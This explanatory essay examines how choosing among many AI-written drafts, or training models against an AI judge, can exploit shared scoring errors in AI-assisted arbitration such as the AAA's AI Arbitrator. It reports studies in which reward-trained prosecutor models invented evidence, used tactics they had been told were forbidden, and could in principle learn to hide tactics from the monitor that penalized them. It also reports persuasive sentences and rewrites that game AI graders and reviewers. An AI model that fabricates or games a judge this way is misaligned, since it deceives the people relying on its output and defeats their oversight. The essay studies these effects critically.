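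Khan and colleagues say their findings apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The findings also depend on the judge knowing less than the debaters. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard question sets with no hidden text, and on nine it did worse than with simpler methods. When the model judge in the main experiment read the story itself, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. An arbitrator's system that can read the whole site diary should need the parties' arguments less and be harder for either party to mislead.

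### A reply, selected or not

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same amount of selection when they measured the judge's accuracy in debates, so their results can't show whether the right side benefits from selecting its own arguments or from having an opponent who answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated the two in a 2026 study using programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, all of which have checkable solutions. The model that wrote the solutions could choose which answer to defend, so merit here means that the selected solution is correct.

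Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of more than 50,000 texts per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that a solution was correct, given the arguments about it.

Because they had all these texts, the researchers could vary the selection on each side separately. For every solution, they first worked out which critique the critic would choose and how the judge would rate the solution after reading that critique. They then selected among the solutions using this reduced score. In the building dispute, draft 11 might get a nine on its own but a three once the owner has quoted the diary on the crane, while draft 4 drops only from seven to six. A contractor who selects on the marks after a reply would therefore send draft 4 instead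 of draft 11.

Without a critic, selection on the programming problems led to overoptimization. The selected solutions got higher scores from the judge, but fewer of them were correct. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding a critic lowered the judge's scores and raised accuracy for both programming and proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further for programming and puzzles but lowered it for proofs. Part of these changes could have come from the extra text, so Arcadia Alignment also let the solver think longer instead. Debate still did better than longer thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on proofs.

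Selecting the best of ten critiques, however, protected the judge hardly better than using an ordinary one. This weakens the argument that both sides need to select among drafts, at least for tasks like these, and suggests that an owner with one competent reply may not need to generate sixteen.

The evidence is thin, however. The main results rest on 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment says its method couldn't detect small benefits from a better critic. Even the unselected critic was as capable as the model it criticized. A bug in a program is also easier to demonstrate than a misleading account of a building delay. Finally, the models had to argue without thinking first, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt the critics.

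### Prosecutors rewarded for a juror's belief

The experiments in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lack both protections. They used 1,221 cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. One model acted as prosecutor and addressed a model juror three times, and after each turn the juror gave the probability that the defendant was guilty. Nobody spoke for the defence. The juror couldn't see the list and was told in its prompt that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true.

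The researchers trained the prosecutors by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce texts that earn a high reward. The reward was the rise in the probability of guilt the juror assigned, plus a small bonus for following the required format. After 100 rounds of training, they tested the prosecutors on 100 cases not used in training. Merit in this experiment means keeping to the evidence, and the researchers didn't measure whether the juror reached the right verdict.

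With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10% probability of guilt, the average rise in that probability went from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The largest possible rise was 0.90, so the trained prosecutor had almost reached the limit. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the average rise went from 0.37 to 0.86.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six, although the trained prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, it cited video surveillance from a public house, even though the records end in 1913. It also invented a handwritten note and said the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

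The increase was smaller with a neutral juror, who started at 50%. After training, 73% of the arguments to neutral jurors contained at least one fabrication, compared with nearly all arguments to stubborn ones. The listed evidence may not be enough to convince a juror who wants overwhelming proof. Fabrication also spread to tasks outside the training, where the models had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet.

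### The tactics that went with success

Wei and colleagues wanted to know what the reward favoured, so they collected 8,800 arguments to the stubborn juror from the two models under various prompts. Another model checked each argument for 42 tactics, of which the researchers considered 31 legitimate and 11 illegitimate. Some cases are easier to win, and some prompts produce better arguments, so they removed the average effects of case and prompt before calculating how each tactic correlated with the juror's final probability.

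Distorting real evidence, inventing evidence, and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly correlated with success, and all three are illegitimate. They also increased the most during training. Logical argument and anchoring, which means setting an early reference point, correlated with success too, so the reward didn't require dishonesty, but it was the same for honest and dishonest wins.

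The correlations can't show that fabrication persuaded the juror, since more forceful arguments may use more of every tactic. The same model also played the juror and checked for tactics, so it may have been more likely to detect a tactic that had persuaded it. Still, a juror told to take every claim as true has no reason to discount an invented one. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their human participants no such instruction and found no sign that false claims persuaded them more than true ones.

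### Deception or hallucination

Wei and colleagues call a prosecutor model's false claim deception if the model can identify it as false, and hallucination if it can't. To tell them apart, they took 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They showed the model the evidence list again and asked whether the claim was a true fact about the case. If the model answered no, it could recognize the fabrication and had made the claim anyway, while a yes suggested a mistake.

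They asked in two ways. One presented the case on its own, and the other put the model back in the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer. They also gave each set of claims to versions of the model from all three stages of training.

Both kinds of fabrication occurred. Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But later versions of the model were worse at recognizing the same claims as false, and all versions made more errors when put back in the prosecutor's role. Wei and colleagues interpret this as hallucination under pressure. A model in the prosecutor's role may also sometimes continue to lie when the judge asks about a claim, in which case some of the apparent mistakes are deception.

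### Rules, examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutors a prompt that defined all 42 tactics and forbade the illegitimate ones. This reduced the number of illegitimate tactics per case by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger. Training the models beforehand on examples without forbidden tactics reduced the number further. Most of the improvement disappeared once the researchers began rewarding the models only for the juror's belief. Some models listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their reasoning and then used them.

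Penalties had a more lasting effect. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each illegitimate tactic in an argument, so three tactics cancelled out the most an argument could earn by fully persuading a stubborn juror. The best results came from combining the penalty, the prompt with the rules, and clean examples written by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini.

| Measures, after 200 rounds | Illegitimate tactics (4B / 8B) | Rise in juror's belief (4B / 8B) |
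|---|---|---|
| Rules and penalty | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
| Rules, clean examples and penalty | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

Penalizing dishonesty made the gain in persuasion smaller. With the reward for belief alone, the rise in the juror's belief had grown by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. The penalties worked better against bullying the juror than against distorting or inventing evidence, which would matter most to the building's owner.

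The same model imposed the penalties and later counted the tactics, so the prosecutors could in principle have learned to hide tactics from it. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 arguments, and half of the sampled models had been trained with penalties. The agreement is reassuring, although the reviewers saw the model's verdicts before giving their own.

The team also taught the models to recognize fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but kept using illegitimate tactics about as often as before, because those tactics still increased their reward. This ability would be more useful for filtering the contractor's drafts, because a filter works regardless of how the writing model tends to behave.

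### Why training presses harder than choosing

The rise from one fabrication to more than six is weak evidence of what a contractor would get from sixteen drafts. Best-of-n can make a kind of argument at most n times as likely, but training has no such limit. Each round of training starts from the model the previous round produced, so a kind of argument that the original model almost never wrote can become typical. The model also carries what it learns in one case over to the next, whereas the contractor's selection affects only the one statement. Arcadia Alignment gives this as a reason best-of-n can't fully stand in for training, which may teach the model a trick that works on the judge in every case.

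For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose an untrained prosecutor makes an average of one fabricated claim per case, and the number varies between drafts according to a Poisson distribution. About one draft in 1,700 would then contain six or more. Even a scorer that always chose the draft with the most fabrications out of sixteen would submit one with six or more only about 1% of the time. Its choice would contain an average of about three fabricated claims, half as many as the trained model produced without selection.

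Even three inventions would be bad in a position statement, and a real scorer might choose a draft with fewer. But the calculation assumes a model that was not trained to persuade. If a developer had trained the contractor's chatbot as Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors, the first draft could contain six inventions, and limiting the number of drafts would not prevent them.

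## Whether one model's score carries over to another

The contractor may not know which model the arbitrator's system runs on. It could be the chatbot's own model, a related one such as a larger version from the same company, or one from a different company.

The table extends the earlier invented example, in which the chatbot's marks combined merit, a bias towards confident prose and random noise, and the contractor submitted the highest-marked of sixteen drafts. The assumption is that a deciding judge using the same model repeats all of the chatbot's errors, one using a related model shares only the bias, and one using an unrelated model shares no errors. The submitted draft has the same merit in all three cases, because it is chosen using only the chatbot's marks. The choice of deciding judge determines how much the chatbot's errors raise the draft's final score.

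| Deciding judge | Rise in its score | Rise in merit | Share of the chatbot's gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2.79 | 1.12 | 100% |
| Related model | 2.23 | 1.12 | 80% |
| Unrelated model | 1.12 | 1.12 | 40% |

If the final judge is the same model the contractor used to choose the draft, 60% of the contractor's gain in score comes from the model's scoring error, while an unrelated model rewards only the real improvement. If the chatbot gives its highest scores to drafts with invented letters, the chosen draft's merit can fall in all three cases, but an unrelated judge is the most likely to mark the contractor down for it.

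When part of a score gain remains under a different judge, that part could reflect merit, errors the judges share, or both. Researchers can narrow this down by counting the mistakes the models have in common or by having the models score texts of known merit.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 42.3% among 349 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a party can benefit from a shared mistake regardless of why the models share it.

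Two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often, but only by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common. Using a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee different judgments. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

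Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to judging a position statement, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because a human rating that is too low makes every model's rating look too high.

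Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 83%, their CAPA is about 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

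Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without access to the solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. If the same holds for persuasive text, a contractor whose chatbot resembles the arbitrator's system could have an advantage even before selecting among drafts.

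Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent models acting as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two answers was better in 400 labelled pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. At those rates, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

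Wrong labels could also produce a correlation of about 0.56, if 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged about 3% of the pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels made little difference for a group of weaker judges, but judges that make so few errors are far more sensitive to wrong labels. Their second dataset is better evidence of shared error, because the same three models were right only 71% of the time on it and their errors correlated at 0.60, which a few wrong labels couldn't explain.

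### When one judge selects and another decides

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested something close to the contractor's method on 80 rejected conference papers, changing only the abstract. In each of five rounds, a model usually wrote four versions, an AI reviewer rated each one six times, and the best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. With the best of three rewording styles for each paper, ratings clearly rose for about 38% of papers when the same model selected and decided. Among these successes, the average rise on a ten-point scale was 1.31 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT 5.4 Mini, though the average over all papers would be lower.

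Li and colleagues report that the gains carried over to other review instructions and to other models, both from the same family and from a different one. An author therefore doesn't need to know which model will review the paper. The experiments behind each paper stayed the same, so most of the rise in scores was probably scoring error, although a clearer abstract can have some merit of its own.

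Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, report figures that let us calculate the surviving share for answers to Swiss law exams. They optimized the instructions for writing answers instead of selecting single answers. Over six rounds, a model revised its instructions using one judge's marks and kept the version that scored highest on 240 questions. Another judge then marked its answers to 2,541 new questions. Qwen3-32B was the lenient judge and DeepSeek-V3 the strict one. The table gives gains in points out of 100, first for the judge used in optimization and then for the other judge.

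| Writing model | Lenient, then strict judge | Share surviving | Strict, then lenient judge | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45, 7.17 | 132% | 3.40, 2.31 | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20, 3.50 | 83% | 2.79, 1.00 | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51, 3.92 | 60% | 4.72, 3.21 | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74, 12.06 | 179% | 5.97, 5.77 | 97% |

Some shares exceed 100%, perhaps because the strict judge's marks started lower and had more room to rise. For three of the four writing models, the strict judge gave higher marks to answers from instructions tuned to the lenient judge than to those from instructions tuned to itself. Elganayni and colleagues explain that the strict judge's comments led to narrow rules about particular articles of law, while the lenient judge's led to a general structure that suited most questions. At least for this method, access to the deciding judge is therefore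 less of an advantage than it seems.

No lawyer marked the new answers, so the gains could reflect better legal analysis or a layout that both judges score highly. The shares are also probably too high for the contractor's case. Instructions have to work on hundreds of questions, whereas a single draft can win because of one phrase that one judge happens to score highly.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), optimization raised a research agent's score on 12 new tasks by 0.069 according to judges from the model family used in the optimization, and by 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different family. Because the gain also appeared with a different family's judge, it looks more like a real improvement. Claude also agreed with a person's labels at least as well as the original judges did, on 91.1% of decisions about a citation's relevance and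 80.0% of decisions about whether it supported a claim. However, that person was one of the researchers and labelled only 48 citations, and the gain was measured on only 12 tasks.

A text's scores from different judges also depend on which model wrote it. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 conference papers without selection among versions, and its rewrites gained more than GPT-5.1's with all three reviewer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) reports that rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average score from every reviewer, while GPT-5.5's gained almost nothing on average because reviewers reacted to them differently.

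### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, isolated the errors that judges share by counting how many wrong answers each judge accepted. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning. It then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions and was trained to produce more of the kind it accepted. About 20% of its answers were correct both before and after training, but the wrong ones became more convincing, including to judges not used in training.

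| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Share of the rise that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 35% |

The related judges picked up 77% to 97% of the error, and the unrelated ones 35% to 60%. These figures come from the run that Zhou calls the most conservative of three. Gemma already accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers before training, so its acceptance rate had less room to rise. The percentages might also differ for best-of-n, which applies less optimization pressure than training.

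Zhou tested best-of-16 selection, without training, on 120 programming problems. When the smallest Qwen model chose among its own programs, 29% of its choices worked, compared with 27% without selection. But the gap between the share it accepted and the share that worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. Other judges choosing from the same programs also overrated their favourites, depending on their instructions. But each judge made its own choice, so the test doesn't show how one judge's favourite would score with another.

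Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, held merit fixed in another way, by adding persuasive sentences to wrong solutions from six sets of mathematics problems. For each type of sentence, the table shows the number of sets on which it raised a judge's average mark.

| Added sentence | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the judge's past assessments | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
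| Asks the judge to reward the writer's effort | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Claims an expert's approval | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Claims that most people agree | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Asks for sympathy | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two appeals moved all four judges mostly in the same direction, so a party could use one model to select drafts containing them and expect some benefit when another model judges. A claim of majority support raised the smaller Qwen model's marks on five sets but lowered GPT-4o's on all six, by about 4.5% on average. The two Qwen models reacted in opposite ways to requests for sympathy. Even related judges can therefore differ on a cue, and a contractor who selects for the wrong cue may lose marks.

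### Panels of judges

Drafting parties and arbitration services could both use several judges to try to correct one judge's mistakes. Early experiments made this look very effective. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with five reward models trained on the same data, but with different random starting points and data order. They selected among up to 12,500 answers (8.4 nats). Selecting by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, led to no overoptimization. Selecting by the plain average did lead to overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, because one very high score can outweigh several low ones.

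Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that panels of reward models that had differed since the start of their general training worked better than panels whose models differed only in the final stage. Neither kind of panel eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors.

If each judge's mark is merit plus a shared bias plus private noise, averaging five marks cuts the noise variance to a fifth but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose the arbitration service in the invented example replaces its related model with five that all share the bias. The contractor's expected gain stays at 2.23 points, because the deciding judge's private noise never contributed to it. If only three of the five have the bias, the part of the gain due to bias falls from 1.12 points to 0.67.

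If the contractor instead uses a panel of five such judges to choose among the sixteen drafts, the selected draft has slightly more merit (1.22 points above average instead of 1.12), but it also has 1.22 points of bias. The panel's marks are less noisy, so the contractor selects more efficiently for everything the judges share, including their bias.

Researchers have since measured how much independent information real panels contain. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

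n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain and colleagues created ten judges by using five open models with two prompts each. The correlation between the judges was 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

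The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation in the error rate, so it doesn't predict a panel's accuracy. Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% accuracy compared with 71.8%) and did worse on another (77.7% compared with 84.2%). Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

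Requiring judges to agree unanimously is stricter than averaging their scores, but it also fails when they all make the same mistake. Zhou's panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma accepted an answer only if all three agreed, yet it accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. When Zhou trained the writing model against the panel itself, the figure rose to 73%. Coste and colleagues probably had better results because their reward models were small and made many errors that the other models didn't share, which taking the lowest score removes.

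### What an arbitration service can change

An arbitration service can make the contractor's selection less effective by using a judge whose errors differ from those of common chatbots. A different company's model may help, as Llama did in Zhou's experiment. But Hossain and colleagues found that the average error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

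The small models were right only 66% of the time, though, so a service that relied on them would avoid the shared errors but make new ones. A panel of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. On the harder dataset, the panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three models together 68.0%.

Rewording the prompt can greatly change a judge's marks without making them more accurate. Under strict instructions, Zhou's Llama judge rejected every wrong program but also 90% of the correct ones. Under balanced instructions, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones.

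Changing the order of work helped far more. A Qwen judge that Zhou told to solve each mathematics problem itself before marking still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before any comparison. An arbitrator's system could work out the number of days from the site diary before it reads either party's statement. The procedure needs a judge that can solve the problem, and the smallest model in Zhou's programming test did worse with it. Zhou also relied on answers that either match or don't, whereas responsibility for a delay often depends on contested readings of the contract.

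The service could measure its exposure using old disputes for which it knows the right award. It would have several popular chatbots choose among drafts for each side, then check how far its own system's awards moved from the right figure. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share.

People may share fewer of the chatbot's errors than other models do. In Kohli's comparison, the number of independent votes was 4.0 to 5.8 for people on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Professional writers also disagreed with chatbots about style more often than chance would predict. But Li and colleagues warn that a favourable AI review can sway the person who makes the final decision. An arbitrator who works out a figure from the diary before reading the system's proposal will probably catch more of its errors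 than one who starts from the proposal and looks for reasons to change it.

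## How much selection writing assistants and dispute services apply

The number of drafts compared in experiments on overoptimization ranges from two to 60,000. Where a real contractor falls in that range depends on how often people ask a chatbot for another version, how much of the choosing they leave to a program, and whether anyone sells a program that imitates the arbitrator well.

### Asking for another version

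Nobody seems to have published how often people regenerate a chatbot's answer before using it. The nearest figures suggest most people stop early. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports usage logs from a commercial assistant for creative work. Sessions averaged 2.04 prompts, or 2.65 in the chat feature. Of chat users, 44.4% reworded a request, but mostly to change something in the result, such as the colour or font. Even if every prompt had produced an independent draft and the user had kept the best one, choosing among two or three drafts would apply only 0.19 to 0.43 nats of selection.

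People ask for more versions when they write something long. *CoWriter* (2026) logged sessions of about an hour in which people wrote a document with an AI agent. The agent revised the document an average of 9.4 times in the baseline system and 13.1 times in the researchers' own system. Each revision started from the current text, so the revisions weren't alternative drafts of the same passage. If the writer had compared each revision with the previous version and kept the better one, thirteen such choices would amount to very roughly 2.5 nats of selection, about as much as picking the best of 32 drafts. This estimate excludes the effect of the revising itself on the text.

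Some products have shown several drafts at once. Google's Bard offered three versions of an answer when it launched in 2023. But a new version often adds little. *Ask Again* (2026) put the same questions to AI services many times and compared the lists of recommendations they gave. Fewer than one pair in a thousand matched word for word, but on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT's lists averaged about 0.95, compared with about 0.69 for Gemini's. Someone who regenerates a position statement in ChatGPT may well be choosing among wordings of the same case, though the study compared recommendations, not position statements.

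A contractor choosing among three drafts also judges them differently from a script. The contractor knows about the broken crane and can reject a draft that blames the drawings for all forty days. The contractor's taste in prose probably differs from a chatbot's too, so the choice is less likely to accumulate errors that an AI arbitrator shares. A script that scores two hundred drafts applies 4.3 nats of selection, ten times as much as a choice among three, and nobody needs to read the 199 rejected drafts.

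### Before the first draft appears

Even when a contractor sends a chatbot's first draft, that text already reflects a great deal of optimization, because developers usually train chatbots to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.

Suppose the reward model's scores were normally distributed before training, and training raised their average by s standard deviations while changing as little else as possible. The KL divergence would then be s²/2 nats. Raising the average by two standard deviations would give a divergence of 2 nats, and the trained model's average first draft would score as well as the best of about 27 drafts from the untrained model. Real training changes much more than this minimum, and developers don't generally publish how far the scores have moved.

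The optimization may affect how a case reads even though it isn't aimed at arbitrators. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model used statistics and expert opinion in their essays more often than people who wrote alone, and drew less on personal experience. A language model classified the arguments by type, and the comparison can't separate the effect of reward-model training from that of the texts the model had learned from. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) cites a warning by Padmakumar and He that writing with a model tuned on human feedback can make different people's texts more alike, because they accept similar suggestions.

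If an arbitrator's system overrates the kind of prose that chatbots write by default, comparing a selected draft with an ordinary chatbot draft misses part of the undeserved advantage, because the ordinary draft already has it. An owner who writes the reply without a chatbot would be at a disadvantage even if the contractor submitted the chatbot's first draft.

### Predicting a grade or a reaction

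Some writing tools now include a proxy judge. In August 2025, Grammarly announced one tool that estimates a paper's grade and another that predicts how readers will respond. Someone who revises until the predicted grade stops rising is selecting drafts using a model of the teacher's grading.

How much selection a student applies depends on when they stop. If one draft in five gets a predicted A, a student who generates fresh drafts until one does applies 1.61 nats of selection, about as much as picking the best of twelve drafts. A student who learns from the tool's comments how to support a claim properly may also write better next time, which selection alone can't achieve.

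The effect of selection depends on which reaction a tool predicts. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared several ways of steering a chatbot by people's likely responses. Favouring messages likely to get any reply produced the highest share of controversial messages. Favouring those likely to get a long and joyful reply cut that share to 8.5%, from 17% for the unsteered chatbot. A tool that predicts whether the arbitrator will follow the argument would probably change a statement in different ways from one that predicts whether the arbitrator will be impressed.

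### Four versions of every paragraph

Counting whole drafts can badly understate the selection pressure, because people often edit one passage at a time. Suppose the contractor's statement has ten paragraphs, and the contractor asks for four versions of each, has the chatbot score them, and keeps the best one. That takes forty paragraph drafts, as much text as four complete statements.

Choosing the best of four versions gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the model's unselected output. If a contractor does this independently for each of ten paragraphs, the divergences add up to 6.4 nats, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of a thousand whole drafts.

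To work out the gain in score, assume that the paragraphs' scores are independent, vary equally and add up to the score of the whole statement. If each paragraph's score has a standard deviation of 1, the whole statement's has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. Selection raises each paragraph by 1.03 on average and the ten together by 10.3, which is 3.26 standard deviations of the whole. For k paragraphs with m versions each,

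gain = √k × expected highest of m standard normal scores.

| Method | Paragraph drafts needed | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 for each paragraph | 20 | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Best of 16 whole statements | 160 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Best of 4 for each paragraph | 40 | 6.36 | 3.26 |
| Best of 1,000 whole statements | 10,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Picking the better of two versions of each paragraph gains as much as the contractor's original choice among sixteen statements, with an eighth of the text. Forty paragraphs can form about a million statements, and choosing paragraph by paragraph finds the one with the highest total. The best of a million independent statements would score higher, at about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, but these statements aren't independent because they share the same forty paragraphs.

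These assumptions favor a large gain. When a chatbot writes a whole statement at once, a confident opening probably leads to confident paragraphs after it. If paragraph scores within a statement have a correlation of 0.2, whole statements vary more, and the same 10.3 points amount to only 1.95 standard deviations, about the gain from picking the best of 24 whole drafts. If nearly all the variation is in the paragraph on what caused the delay, the gain falls to little more than one standard deviation. Paragraph scores also may not be additive. The best paragraph on the drawings might attribute all forty days of delay to them while the best one on the schedule attributes fifteen to the crane, and an arbitrator would mark the statement down for the contradiction.

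Gao and colleagues' warning against comparing methods by KL divergence applies here. Suppose again that one whole draft in 200 contains an invented letter, and that the chatbot always ranks the passage with the letter first. The more text the chatbot writes, the more likely the letter is to get into the submitted statement. The chance is about 2% with forty drafts of single paragraphs and over 99% with a thousand drafts of the whole statement, although the two methods have similar KL divergences and almost the same gain in score.

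A bias that affects ordinary prose, by contrast, benefits the contractor in every paragraph. In the earlier example where both judges overrated a confident tone, choosing the best of four drafts for each paragraph would raise the arbitrator's score by about 4.1 points, half of them undeserved. Choosing the best of sixteen whole statements would raise it by 2.2.

None of this needs unusual resources. In *CoWriter*, the agents wrote an average of 5,000 to 7,000 words per session, at a model cost of about five dollars. Forty 100-word paragraphs total 4,000 words. A contractor could therefore apply as much selection pressure as choosing among a thousand drafts in an ordinary hour of writing, without thinking of it as a search.

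### The AI Arbitrator's procedure

The contractor's invented dispute resembles the cases that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) accepts for its AI Arbitrator, which opened on November 3, 2025. The service covers two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and both parties have to opt in. In Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), the construction lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler describe such disputes as typically small and fairly standardized. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published by the AAA, excludes cases with live witnesses or complex factual issues. The contractor's claim would fit if the diary is enough to establish what caused the delay, but perhaps not if someone has to testify about the crane.

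Under the November 2025 version of the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, the contractor pays $2,500 to file and then has ten business days to submit a statement, evidence and legal authority. The owner then has ten business days to respond, and can use the response to bring up the crane. The contractor files last, with another ten business days to reply.

The AI system summarizes each side's claims, evidence and law, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. A human arbitrator reviews this material and the key issues. The system then analyzes each issue and drafts an award, which the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite before signing. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties don't see the issue analyses or the draft award. After the final award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical and arithmetical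 errors, but not to reconsider the decision.

The rules require parties to behave honestly, so an invented letter would break them. They don't limit how a party drafts its statement or how many versions it tries.

### A trial run with the same reasoning

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a nonbinding decision using "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator." The association's *Resolution Simulator* page later gave August as the launch date. It lists documents-only commercial and construction disputes as eligible, except international cases and disputes between health insurers and care providers.

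The user uploads both sides' claims, evidence and legal authority. The simulator identifies the issues and summarizes the case, and the user corrects the summaries if necessary. The simulator then produces an analysis with citations to the record and a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part, and the other party doesn't have to agree. In a real case the AAA keeps the issue analyses and the draft award from the parties, but the simulator gives one party something close to both before filing.

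That makes it a far better proxy judge than a general chatbot, but it still differs from the deciding judge, because a human signs the real award and the owner writes the real response. A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine* points out that an AI assessment may reinforce the submitting party's own story. If the contractor uploads a weak response for the owner and leaves out the crane, a simulated award of thirty-eight days is a poor guide to what will happen. To get a useful forecast, the contractor has to write the best response the owner could make.

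The AAA promotes the simulator for "testing strategies" and calls the process repeatable. Its published descriptions list no price or limit on the number of runs. The law firm Dechert advises parties to use clear headings and logically ordered exhibits so that the AI can follow them, and suggests testing the full set of documents in the simulator.

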